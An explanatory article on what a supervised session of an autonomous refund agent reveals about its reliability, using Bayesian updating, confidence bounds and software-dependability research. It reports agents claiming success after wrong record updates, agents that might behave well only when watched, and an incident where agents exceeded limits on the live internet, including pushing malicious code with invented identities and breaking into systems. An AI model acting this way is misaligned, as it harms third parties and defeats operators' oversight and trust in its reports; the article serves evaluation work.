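# How much a supervised test session tells an operator about an autonomous agent

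## The operator's question and the tools for answering it

An autonomous AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks by using tools to do things like look up records, write to customers and move money. Before a business lets an agent work alone, somebody usually watches it do a few tasks and has to decide what can be concluded from them. Assessors of safety-critical software faced the same question decades before language models existed, when they asked how much a string of successful tests should reassure them.

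Suppose a shop wants an agent to handle refund requests. The agent reads the customer's message, finds the order, checks the shop's refund policy, and then pays, refuses, or passes the case to a human. The operator is the person or team that supervises the agent and decides what it may do. Before testing the agent, the operator lists what would count as a failure: a wrong amount, a payment to the wrong customer, or a refund that the policy forbids. The operator then watches a session of 20 runs, each of which is one attempt at one task, from instruction to finish. All 20 are clean runs, meaning that the operator recorded no failures, though something may have gone wrong unnoticed.

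The operator must now decide the agent's scope, meaning the tasks, inputs, permissions, duration and number of copies it is authorized for. The agent might pay refunds under 50 euros without approval, pay refunds of any size, or work the night shift in forty copies, or a person might still approve each payment. How good the agent must be depends on its scope. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own, because a person reviews an assistant's errors before they take effect.

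### Capability, failure rate and severe failure

A clean session gives very unequal support to three conclusions that an operator may be tempted to draw all at once: that the agent can do refunds, that it seldom gets them wrong, and that it will never do anything terrible.

Capability is the easiest to establish. If the agent has completed a refund correctly, it can complete a refund. How often it fails is harder to establish, because the same agent can handle the same request well one day and badly the next. Rabanser and colleagues ran each of their test tasks five times, with the randomness setting at zero for every model that had one, and the results still varied. Small differences in computer arithmetic and server load are enough to cause this variation. The natural quantity to ask about is therefore the failure probability, the unknown chance that a run drawn from a stated scope fails.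 *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of the field, concludes that testers have to run the same task several times, which is expensive.

Two measures distinguish capability from reliability. Researchers who test code-writing models use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. For customer service, where a retry comes too late, *τ-bench* (2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, averaged over tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, measured both with k = 20. They built 507 business tasks, including refunds, in which the agent talks to a simulated user and works on a private copy of a company's records. A program then checks those records and fails the attempt if any change is wrong, missing or extra. Qwen3.8-27B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, solved 89.35% of the tasks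 at least once in 20 attempts and 10.93% in all 20.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best single-attempt success rate in the same study, 66.50%, and completed 47.53% of the tasks in all 20 attempts. If every task had carried the same 66.5% chance of success, the model would have completed only about 3 tasks in 10,000 on all 20 attempts, so its failures must have been concentrated in particular tasks. A failure probability therefore applies to an agent on a particular mix of tasks, and it is of little use unless the operator quoting it states what that mix is.

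Then there is the failure that the shop could not live with: the agent refunds an entire day's orders, say, or sends one customer's details to another. Rabanser and colleagues examined the conversations from *τ-bench*'s simulated customer service for violations of this sort. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind for every model, and violations of high severity were rare (a language model did the grading, which they count among the study's limitations). They score safety as

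1 − (probability of a violation) × (average severity when one occurs)

and they keep this score out of their overall reliability average, on the ground that averaging would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and catastrophically the other 1%. That seems right, but the product can hide the same thing. On their scale a minor violation has severity 0.25 and a grave one 1.0, so an agent with minor violations in 4% of its runs gets exactly the score of an agent with grave violations in 1%. No shop would be indifferent between the two. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends a more cautious practice: report the frequency and the severity of errors separately, combine nothing into a single score, and fix the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin.

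### Bayes' rule in odds form

To say how far a session should move the operator's opinion on any of these matters, one needs a rule for revising opinions. Bayes' rule is that rule, and its most convenient form uses odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability of its rival, so that a probability of 75% corresponds to odds of 3 to 1. The rule reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

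The prior odds are the operator's odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true.

Suppose the operator wonders whether the agent compares the purchase date with the shop's 30-day limit or ignores dates. The operator gives odds of 1 to 2 that it compares dates, a probability of one third. Then a customer asks for a refund on day 45, and the agent refuses. An agent that compares dates would refuse perhaps 90% of the time, since it misreads a date now and then. An agent that ignores dates might still refuse 30% of the time for other reasons, such as a missing receipt. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so the posterior odds are 3 to 2, a probability of 60%. If the agent had granted the refund, the ratio would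 have been 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, and the probability would have dropped below 7%.

Ratios from several observations multiply if the observations are independent under each hypothesis. A second refusal of the same kind would bring the odds to 9 to 2, a probability of about 82%.

If the request arrives on day 10 with everything in order, an agent that compares dates and an agent that ignores them will pay the refund with practically the same probability. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and multiplying the operator's odds by 1 leaves them unchanged, even after 20 such requests. An operator who has watched 20 correct refunds of this kind has learned nothing about whether the agent compares dates. *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the general principle that relevant evidence must be capable of discriminating between the truth and the falsity of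 the hypothesis.

The same 20 routine refunds are strong evidence that the agent can find an order and issue a payment, because an agent that could not would almost certainly have failed at least one of them. The strength of the evidence from a session therefore depends on which hypotheses it is supposed to distinguish.

Two operators who start from different odds will generally end at different odds, but they can still agree on the factor of 3. Much of the rule's appeal is that it isolates the part of a disagreement that the evidence can address. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* says that likelihood ratios "carry the full import of the evidence".

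However, the rule compares only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of. The agent might take the customer's word for the date of purchase and never open the order record. If the customer on day 45 gave the true date, such an agent would have been as likely to refuse as one that checks, so the refusal doesn't help the operator tell the two apart. Once the operator allows for this possibility, 60% is only an upper limit on the probability that the agent checks the record. *Inductive Logic* makes the general point that a hypothesis can beat every listed competitor and still not be probable, because an unlisted one may explain the evidence as well or better.

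### Exchangeable runs

To apply Bayes' rule, an operator needs the probability of the whole session under each hypothesis. A session of 20 runs has over a million possible records of clean runs and failures (2 to the power of 20), and no operator has an opinion about how probable each one is. But most operators will accept a simplification that statisticians call exchangeability: the probability of a record depends only on how many failures it contains, not on when they occur. That leaves 21 cases to consider, from no failures to 20.

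Runs are exchangeable for an operator if shuffling the log would not change the operator's conclusions. They are not exchangeable if the agent keeps notes from one run to the next, or if somebody corrected its instructions after run 8, because a failure in run 3 then means something different from a failure in run 19.

The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that anyone who regards a sequence of yes-or-no outcomes as exchangeable, however long it continues, must reason exactly as if there were a fixed but unknown failure probability p, the runs were independent draws given p, and p itself had a probability distribution. That distribution is the operator's prior. The theorem therefore justifies the common picture of the agent as a biased coin and the session as a series of tosses.

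The runs are independent only given p. Suppose the operator thinks it equally likely that the agent fails in 1% of runs and that it fails in 25%. The chance that the first run fails is then 13%, the average of the two. After one clean run, the chance that the next one fails drops to about 11%, because the lower failure rate has become more probable, and after one failure it rises to about 24%. If the runs were independent without knowing p, the chance would stay at 13%, and the operator could learn nothing about later runs by watching earlier ones.

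The theorem holds for sequences that could continue indefinitely, but not always for short sequences that could not. Suppose a tester arranges for exactly one of two runs to fail and chooses which at random. The two runs are exchangeable, but no constant p describes them, because a failure in one rules out a failure in the other. The operator's 20 runs therefore have to be the start of a long period of service, as they are meant to be for the refund agent.

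Philosophers disagree about what the theorem shows beyond this. De Finetti took it to mean that we can do without objective chances, and that someone who talks about an unknown p is only expressing a symmetry in their own beliefs. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, reports that this idea is popular among some statisticians and philosophers but not widely accepted. The operator doesn't need to settle the question, because the arithmetic is the same whether p is a fact about the agent or a feature of the operator's opinions.

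If each run fails with probability p, the probability of 20 clean runs is (1 − p) to the power of 20. The ratio of this probability under two values of p is a likelihood ratio, which roughly measures how much the same session contributes to answering each of the operator's three questions. The pairs of hypotheses below are only illustrations.

| Question | Hypotheses compared | Likelihood ratio after 20 runs without such a failure |
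|---|---|---|
| Can the agent do refunds? | fails in 5% of runs, or in 50% | about 376,000 |
| How often does it fail? | fails in 1% of runs, or in 5% | about 2.3 |
| Will it do something severe? | severe failure once in 10,000 runs, or once in 1,000 | about 1.02 |

Such a session settles doubts about basic competence. It barely helps the operator distinguish a good agent from a mediocre one, and it leaves them about as uncertain about severe failures as they were before. The operator also needs a prior to turn a likelihood ratio into a posterior. One who starts by treating every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely would, after the session, put the chance that the next run fails at 1 in 22.

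### Four assumptions

This simple calculation rests on four assumptions:

1. The runs are independent, given the failure probability.
2. The operator notices every failure.
3. Future runs resemble the observed ones.
4. The agent behaves the same when nobody is watching.

Each of them can fail. For instance, independence is doubtful if all 20 customers are returning the same faulty toaster, because any misunderstanding the agent has about toasters will carry through all 20 runs, and they will tend to go right or wrong together.

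Failures can also escape notice. Li and colleagues found many failed attempts in which the agent had made valid changes to the records and ended the conversation normally. Some agents reported success after updating the wrong record. An operator who reads the replies but does not check the database would record such a run as successful.

David Hume made famous the assumption that future cases will resemble past ones, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* explains why nobody can prove it. The assumption is not a truth of logic, and defending it on the grounds that it has held so far is circular. An operator can set Hume's problem aside and ask the narrower question of whether next month's requests will come from the same mix as the 20 in the session. The mix may well change in December, or after the shop starts selling insurance.

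The agent may act differently when nothing around it suggests a test. An agent that is careful everywhere and an agent that is careful only under observation produce the same clean record while the operator is watching, so the likelihood ratio cannot distinguish them. More runs of the same kind would not change this.

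## What clean runs and failures do to confidence

The 1 in 22 chance that the next run fails comes from a short calculation. With small changes, the same calculation gives an upper limit on the failure probability, the effect of a single failure, and a forecast for unsupervised runs. The results are exact only under the four assumptions above. If an assumption does not hold, the session is usually weaker evidence than the calculation implies.

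### From prior to posterior

Before the session, an operator with a uniform prior gives every value of the failure probability p between 0 and 1 the same weight. After the session, the operator applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each value's weight by the probability of the observed record if p had that value. For 20 clean runs this multiplier is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 0.82 at p = 1%, 0.36 at 5%, 0.12 at 10% and about one in a million at 50%.

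Failures fit into the same scheme. Statisticians usually write the prior as a beta distribution, a family of curves whose height at p is proportional to

pᵃ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

where the positive numbers a and b set the shape. The probability of f failures in n runs is proportional to pᶠ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᶠ. Multiplying the two expressions adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a beta distribution, with a + f in place of a and b + n − f in place of b. Its mean, which is also the chance that the next run fails, is

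(a + f) / (a + b + n)

The uniform prior sets a = b = 1, which is equivalent to adding one imaginary failure and one imaginary clean run to the log. After 20 clean runs, the mean failure probability is therefore 1/22, or about 4.5%.

This special case is the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace introduced in the eighteenth century. In Laplace's example, someone who knew only that the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years should give odds of about 1.8 million to 1 that it will rise tomorrow. He added that anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons has far better grounds for confidence. An operator also knows more about an agent than its number of runs, and a different prior can change the answer a great deal.

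Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) applies the rule to whole products instead of single runs. If a development method has produced n sufficiently reliable products in n attempts, the chance that the next one will be reliable enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For a developer whose first four agents were all reliable enough, the chance that the fifth will be too is 5/6. Littlewood and Strigini thought such figures were probably optimistic, since a new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters.

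### An upper limit on the failure probability

The true failure rate could be well above or below the mean of 4.5%. After the 20 clean runs, an operator who began with the uniform prior puts a 66% probability on a failure rate below 5%, 19% on one below 1%, and 2% on one below 0.1%. The probability that the agent gets more than one refund in ten wrong is still 11%.

The bad end of this range matters most for decisions about scope, so assessors often quote a 95% upper bound, the value that p is below with 95% posterior probability. With the uniform prior, the probability that p exceeds u after n clean runs is (1 − u)ⁿ⁺¹. Setting this probability to 0.05 with n = 20 gives a bound of 13.3%.

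Statisticians who avoid priors get almost the same number. They use the highest failure probability that would still give the agent at least a 5% chance of 20 clean runs, which is 13.9%. The Bayesian bound is a probability statement about this agent, given the prior. This classical bound instead comes with a guarantee about the method: operators who always calculate it this way will get a bound at or above the true failure probability in at least 95% of their sessions.

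The rule of three approximates the 95% upper bound on the failure rate with simple mental arithmetic. After n clean runs, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 20 runs the rule gives 15%, which is slightly too high, but the error soon becomes negligible with more runs.

| Clean runs, no failures | Mean (uniform prior) | Bayesian 95% bound | Classical 95% bound | Rule of three |
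|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.5% | 13.3% | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 1.6% | 4.8% | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 0.99% | 0.99% | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.10% | 0.10% | 0.1% |

Lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many runs. If a person needs five minutes to check a refund properly, checking 300 runs takes 25 hours and checking 3,000 takes 250.

A good agent may also fail such a test. An agent that fails in 0.5% of runs has half the failure rate that a 1% limit allows, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure. The operator can make the test fairer by running it longer and permitting some failures. One failure in 473 runs, or two in 628, also gives a classical bound of 1%, if the operator sets the length and the number of permitted failures in advance.

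### What 20 clean runs can distinguish

Suppose an operator would be happy with an agent that fails in 1% of runs and wants to avoid one that fails in 10%. The better agent has a 99% chance of completing a clean run, and the worse one has a 90% chance, so each clean run multiplies the odds in favor of the better agent by 1.1. Twenty clean runs multiply the odds by 6.7, so an operator who started at even odds would then be 87% sure of having the better agent.

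If refund errors are expensive, the shop may instead need to distinguish an agent that fails in 0.1% of runs from one that fails in 1%. The failure rates again differ by a factor of 10, but each clean run now multiplies the odds that the agent is the more reliable one by only about 1.009. Twenty clean runs multiply those odds by about 1.2, which raises a 50% chance to 55%. The operator would have to watch about 210 clean runs to reach the factor of 6.7.

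In 20 runs, an agent that fails 10% of the time produces two failures on average, so a clean session is evidence against that failure rate. A 1% agent averages 0.2 failures and a 0.1% agent 0.02, so a clean session is the normal result for both and does little to distinguish them. The likelihood ratio after a clean session is roughly e (about 2.7) raised to the difference between the two agents' expected numbers of failures. That difference is 1.8 for the 10% and 1% agents, and 0.18 for the 1% and 0.1% agents.

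### What a single failure does

A failure shifts the odds much more than a clean run does. A failure is ten times as likely from an agent with a 10% failure rate as from one with a 1% rate, so one failure multiplies the odds in favor of the worse agent by 10. It takes about 24 clean runs to offset this. When the two possible rates are 1% and 0.1%, a failure also multiplies the odds by 10, but it takes about 254 clean runs to offset it.

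A failure lowers an operator's confidence more than a clean run raises it, but clean runs are more likely, so the gains and losses balance and the operator is not biased against the agent. An operator might think an agent is equally likely to have a 1% or a 10% failure rate. The next run then has a 94.5% chance of being clean. Because the operator expects a clean run, it would raise the probability of the 1% rate only from 50% to 52.4%. A failure has a 5.5% chance and would lower that probability to 9.1%. The average of the two results, weighted by how likely they are, is exactly 50%.

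Suppose the refund agent had completed 19 clean runs and paid one customer the wrong amount. With the uniform prior, the mean failure probability doubles from 4.5% to 9.1%, and the 95% upper bound rises from 13% to about 21%. The likelihood ratio, which was 6.7 in favor of the 1% agent after a clean session, is now 1.6 in favor of the 10% agent. The operator would need 13 more clean runs to bring the upper bound back to 13%, or a total of 22 more to bring the mean back to 4.5%.

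The operator will probably find out why the amount was wrong, correct the agent's instructions, and want to disregard the failure. But that would mean disregarding the earlier clean runs too, because the agent had the old instructions in those as well. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse it makes the program. They see running the repaired program for a long time without a failure caused by the repair as the only way to gain confidence in it.

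Repairs also bring diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini used test data from a military-style command and control system to estimate the mean time to the next failure after each batch of repairs. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, this estimate rose less than fourfold, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up first, so those that remain are rarer. They take longer to find, and removing each one improves the program less.

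### The runs that nobody watches

An operator who grants autonomy cares less about p itself than about the work to come. The chance that the next m runs are all clean follows from the rule of succession, one run at a time. After 20 clean runs, the chance that the next is clean is 21/22. If it is, the operator has 21 clean runs, and the chance for the following one is 22/23, then 23/24, and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, almost everything cancels, and for n clean runs so far the result is

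(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

The probability that the next 20 runs are all clean is therefore 21/41, or 51%. If forty copies of the refund agent handle five requests each overnight, that makes 200 runs, and the probability that none of them fails is 21/221, or 9.5%.

The 9.5% chance of 200 clean runs comes almost entirely from the possibility that the agent is very good, because a mediocre agent has practically no chance of finishing them all without a failure. Even so, the expected number of failures in the 200 runs is about nine. Treating the agent as if it failed in exactly 1 of every 22 runs ignores the operator's uncertainty about p and puts the chance of 200 clean runs at about 1 in 11,000, which is a thousand times too low.

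Littlewood and Strigini derived the same kind of result for systems that run continuously. They assumed that failures arrive at a constant but unknown rate and gave every possible rate the same prior weight. After a time t₀ without failure, the chance of a further time t without failure is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

Under a uniform prior over all failure rates, a system that has run for a week without failing has even odds of lasting another week, one chance in three of lasting two more, and one in ten of lasting nine more. The two authors concede that this prior is unrealistic, but their main concern was a requirement too strict for testing to show it had been met under any plausible prior. Rules for civil airliners call for less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. An assessor who has no prior opinion and wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must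 first watch the system run for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, without failure.

A strong prior opinion can support a stronger conclusion, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that opinion rather than on the test. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an assessor tests a program for 1,000 hours, sees no failure, and wants to conclude that it has even odds of running for a million hours without one. They show that the assessor must have been almost that confident before the test began.

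*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached the same conclusion without using priors. They modeled each input to a program as an independent trial with a fixed probability of failure. A system that may fail on only one ten-hour flight in a billion needs a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until its first failure would take 1,141,550 years on average, and testing 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114 years. A single failure is also a poor basis for an estimate. To keep the risk of rejecting a good system to 5% and the risk of accepting one ten times worse to 1%, the assessor would have to wait for three failures, which would take the 10,000 copies 342 years.

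Self-driving cars brought the problem to public roads. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far such cars would have to drive without killing anyone to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American traffic caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Writing R for the probability of completing a mile without a death and C for the confidence level, they used

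n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

which is the classical bound solved for the number of trials. The answer is 275 million miles, and the rule of three gives it almost at once, as 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google's test cars had covered 1.3 million miles by then.

The 275 million miles are a minimum, because the calculation assumes that nobody dies during the test. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years of driving by the same fleet. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so the corresponding minimum for injuries is only a few million miles without one. Similarly, a shop can use a few hundred runs to show that wrong amounts are uncommon, but it needs far more to establish that the agent will almost never refund an entire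 day's orders.

Refund agents have one advantage over airliners and cars in testing, because a shop can run a thousand copies against simulated customers in an afternoon. Butler and Finelli considered a similar case in their own field, a system that receives inputs rarely in service but that testers can run quickly. If the system handles one input a day in service and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops from over a million years to 1.3 years. But they warn that testers must also work out whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

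Two decades after their first paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reported in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that fast computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt was now about the test equipment and the test oracle, the procedure that decides whether an output is right. For the shop, 3,000 clean simulated runs support a bound of 0.1% only for failures that its checking program can recognize, and only if real customers behave like the simulated ones. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to readers who thought they had set a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 uses, beyond which testing is useless. The limit depends on the claim, the confidence the assessor wants, and how much testing the assessor can pay for.

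### What 20 runs would show at a measured rate

In the summer of 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body that tests the most capable AI models, measured how often agents did something seriously wrong. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs by seven models on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practicing attacks. The agents had to solve a security challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet.

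AISI counted 19 such actions. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

Ten of the 122 runs went wrong, a rate of 8.2%. If every run independently had this chance of going wrong, the probability of a 20-run session with no failures would be (112/122)²⁰, or about 18%. The rate itself is uncertain, but allowing for this by updating a uniform prior on the 122 runs still gives about 18%.

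The conditions were unusual. AISI wanted to see the models' full capabilities, so it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous behavior. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. The challenge was hard, and in some runs a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the intended limits. Other agents exceeded those limits even when they had all the instructions they needed.

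The 8.2% is therefore not an estimate of how often a refund agent misbehaves, or of how often the same models misbehave in commercial use. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere. It has also changed its testing somewhat since then, and AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports tighter control of internet access and monitoring of runs as they happen.

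It is also doubtful that the runs were independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site and later agents used them. The 18% describes a session whose runs come from the same mixture of models, whereas an operator normally tests a single model. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 43 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for 35. Of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions, nine used Mythos 5, one used GPT-5.6 Sol, and none used the other five models.

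At Mythos 5's failure rate of 21%, 20 independent runs would have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of just under 3%, there would be a 56% chance of seeing none. The other five models had no failures in 44 runs combined, but by the rule of three this is still compatible with an average failure rate of almost 7%.

Anthropic found much rarer failures when it reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It did the review after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In three incidents, a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems. These involved six runs, or about one in 23,500, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by the software developer Willison (2026). This figure is not comparable with AISI's because the environments were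 different and Anthropic was looking for a narrower kind of event.

At this rate, an operator who watches 20 runs has about 1 chance in 1,200 of seeing such a failure, and would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. The count was also incomplete, since a fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

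## How much the prior decides

Most of the calculations so far started from a uniform prior. That prior is also an opinion, and an odd one to hold about an agent that a developer considers ready for customers. Before the first run, it assigns a 50% probability to the agent failing more often than it succeeds, and only 1% to it failing in fewer than 1 run in 100.

The statistician Harold Jeffreys objected that a prior that is uniform on one scale may not be uniform on another. An operator who spreads the weight evenly over the failure probability, for example, does not spread it evenly over the odds of failure. Jeffreys devised a rule that gives the same prior whichever scale the operator uses. For a failure probability, this prior adds half an imaginary failure and half an imaginary clean run to the log, whereas the uniform prior adds one of each. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) note in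 *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that some regulatory guidance suggests the Jeffreys prior.

Other operators have information to put into the prior. One who has seen comparable agents fail in about 10% of runs might add 2 imaginary failures and 18 imaginary clean runs, which statisticians write as Beta(2, 18). One with good reason to expect a 1% failure rate might choose Beta(1, 99). Suppose four operators, each with a different one of the four priors, watch the same 20 clean runs.

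| Prior | Mean failure probability before | Mean after | 95% upper bound after | Probability of a failure rate below 1%, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 4.5% | 13.3% | 1%, then 19% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(½, ½) | 50% | 2.4% | 9% | 6%, then 48% |
| Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 5% | 11.6% | 1.5%, then 6% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.83% | 2.5% | 63%, then 70% |

If the shop needs a failure rate below 1%, one operator now thinks the agent probably meets that requirement, and another thinks it almost certainly does not. The operator with the Beta(1, 99) prior ends up the most confident but has learned the least, since the mean fell only from 1% to 0.83%. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both treated as neutral, yet the uniform prior gives a mean almost twice as high.

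More clean runs would not make the four means agree. They would far outnumber the imaginary clean runs, but the imaginary failures would still be the only failures in the calculation of the mean. After 3,000 clean runs, the four means would range from 0.017% to 0.066%, so the highest would still be four times the lowest. If those runs had included 30 failures, all four means would lie between 1.00% and 1.06%, so the choice of prior matters most when a session has few or no failures.

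### Where a prior can come from

The operator needs a prior they can defend to somebody who doesn't share it. The usual sources are benchmark results, records of similar agents, experience with earlier versions of the agent, and evidence about its design.

A benchmark is the easiest source to consult. In Li and colleagues' business tasks, Claude Opus 5 failed 33.5% of single attempts, so an operator whose agent runs on that model might start from that rate. But the shop's requests may be much simpler than the benchmark's tasks. Records from other shops' refund agents would cover work closer to the shop's own, but perhaps with a different model and refund policy.

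This is the reference class problem. The agent belongs to many classes with different failure rates, and the statistics don't determine which class to use. AISI's 122 runs on simulated networks show how much the choice can matter. Someone predicting GPT-5.6 Sol's behavior in a 123rd run could use the 8.2% rate for all seven models or the rate of just under 3% for that model alone.

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. But narrower classes tend to have less reliable statistics. The 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, rests on a single failure in 35 runs. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, say that the relevance of past experience is "never certain", because the new product may be an anomaly compared with the old ones.

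An operator who doubts that other agents' records apply to its own agent can give those records less weight. Suppose a shop is testing a refund agent, and 2,000 runs of other refund agents contained 200 failures. A prior of Beta(200, 1800) counts every one of those runs as if it came from the shop's own agent, so 20 clean test runs lower the mean failure rate only from 10% to 9.9%. Beta(2, 18) has the same 10% mean but gives the records the weight of 20 runs, so the same session lowers the mean to 5%. How much to discount the records is a matter of judgment.

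An assessor who takes an earlier version of the same agent as the reference class, and reuses its distribution as the prior for the new version, will be too optimistic after clean tests. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that this happens even if the new version is certain to be more reliable.

For example, suppose the operator thought the old version equally likely to fail in 0.1% of runs and in 50%. Then 20 clean runs practically rule out the 50%, and the mean estimated failure rate drops to 0.1%. Now suppose the developer's improvements reduce the 50% rate to 5% and leave the 0.1% rate unchanged. The bad case is less severe but harder to detect, because an agent that fails in 5% of runs often gets through 20 without a failure. The same session therefore leaves a 27% probability on the 5% rate, and the mean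 is 1.4%, fourteen times as high.

Design evidence covers how the developers built and checked the system. Strigini and Povyakalo accept that good practice reduces faults, but they see no scientific basis for deriving a particular failure rate from a list of precautions. Experts can't easily estimate the rate by judgment either. People estimate probabilities well when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters do, but an expert in critical software sees few products and seldom learns their true failure rates.

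Experts have been badly wrong about systems that received far more scrutiny than a refund agent. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) recalls that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly. The first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) therefore proposes experiments to test a theory of certification that starts from an assessor's confidence that software has no faults.

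### Could the agent never fail?

All four priors in the table give zero probability to a failure probability of exactly 0. The forecasts in the previous section became so pessimistic over long periods because an agent that has any chance of failing will eventually fail. This may be too pessimistic for a very simple program, which could have no faults and therefore never fail.

Assessors call this the possibility of perfection. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, count a system as perfect if it will never suffer a critical failure, however long people use it. A refund program that writes clumsy emails can still be perfect in this sense. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, restrict the idea to a specific operating environment and add that nobody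 can ever be certain of perfection. An assessor can still give it a probability.

Even a moderate probability of perfection changes the forecast, because the chance of no failures can never fall below it. Let P be the prior probability of perfection, and suppose that an imperfect system fails with probability q on each run. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m are also clean is

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

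Suppose an assessor knows P, the probability that the agent cannot fail, but not q, its probability of failure per run if it can. Strigini and Povyakalo show that the assessor can safely use the value of q that makes further clean runs least likely. A very high q is practically ruled out by the clean session, and a very low q would cause few later failures, so the worst value lies in between. With P = 50% and 20 clean runs, the chance of another 20 clean runs is at least 83%, compared with 51% under the uniform prior. The chance of 200 more is at least 60%, compared with 9.5%.

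A 50% probability of perfection would be hard to defend for most software. Littlewood and Rushby developed their argument from the protection system of the British nuclear power station Sizewell B, which has two independent ways to shut down the reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought they could plausibly claim this code was free of faults, so the requirement was at most one failure per 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and does much less. Littlewood and Rushby think a claim of perfection might have been possible for such a simple design.

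A language-model agent is much more like the main system. Littlewood and Rushby would support a claim of perfection with a formal specification of the critical properties, a proof that the program satisfies it, and tests without failures. Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will interpret every possible customer message correctly, and the models that Rabanser and colleagues tested gave varying results even on identical tasks. The control functions of self-driving cars are also complex and depend heavily on machine learning, and Bishop and colleagues don't find perfection generally plausible for them. An operator should therefore put the probability that a refund agent never fails very close to zero.

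Perfection is more plausible for a small conventional program that checks the agent's payments from the shop's account. A few lines of code can block every payment above 50 euros. An excessive payment then goes through only if the agent attempts one and the payment limit is faulty. Littlewood and Rushby prove that the two probabilities can be multiplied if both are known. If the agent attempts such a payment in 1 run in 1,000, and the limit has a 1% chance of being faulty, the chance of an excessive payment is at most 1 in 100,000 per run. Multiplying the failure probabilities of two ordinary programs would be a mistake, because both tend to fail on the same difficult cases. The payment limit also doesn't stop the agent from sending 40 euros to the wrong customer.

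### Conservative Bayesian inference

An operator who can't justify a complete prior can still calculate with a partial one. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states what they can defend about the prior, considers every prior consistent with that statement, and reports the least favorable posterior. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, arguing that experts find it hard to state even one or two points of a prior distribution. Zhao, Salako and colleagues extended the approach to upper bounds on the failure probability.

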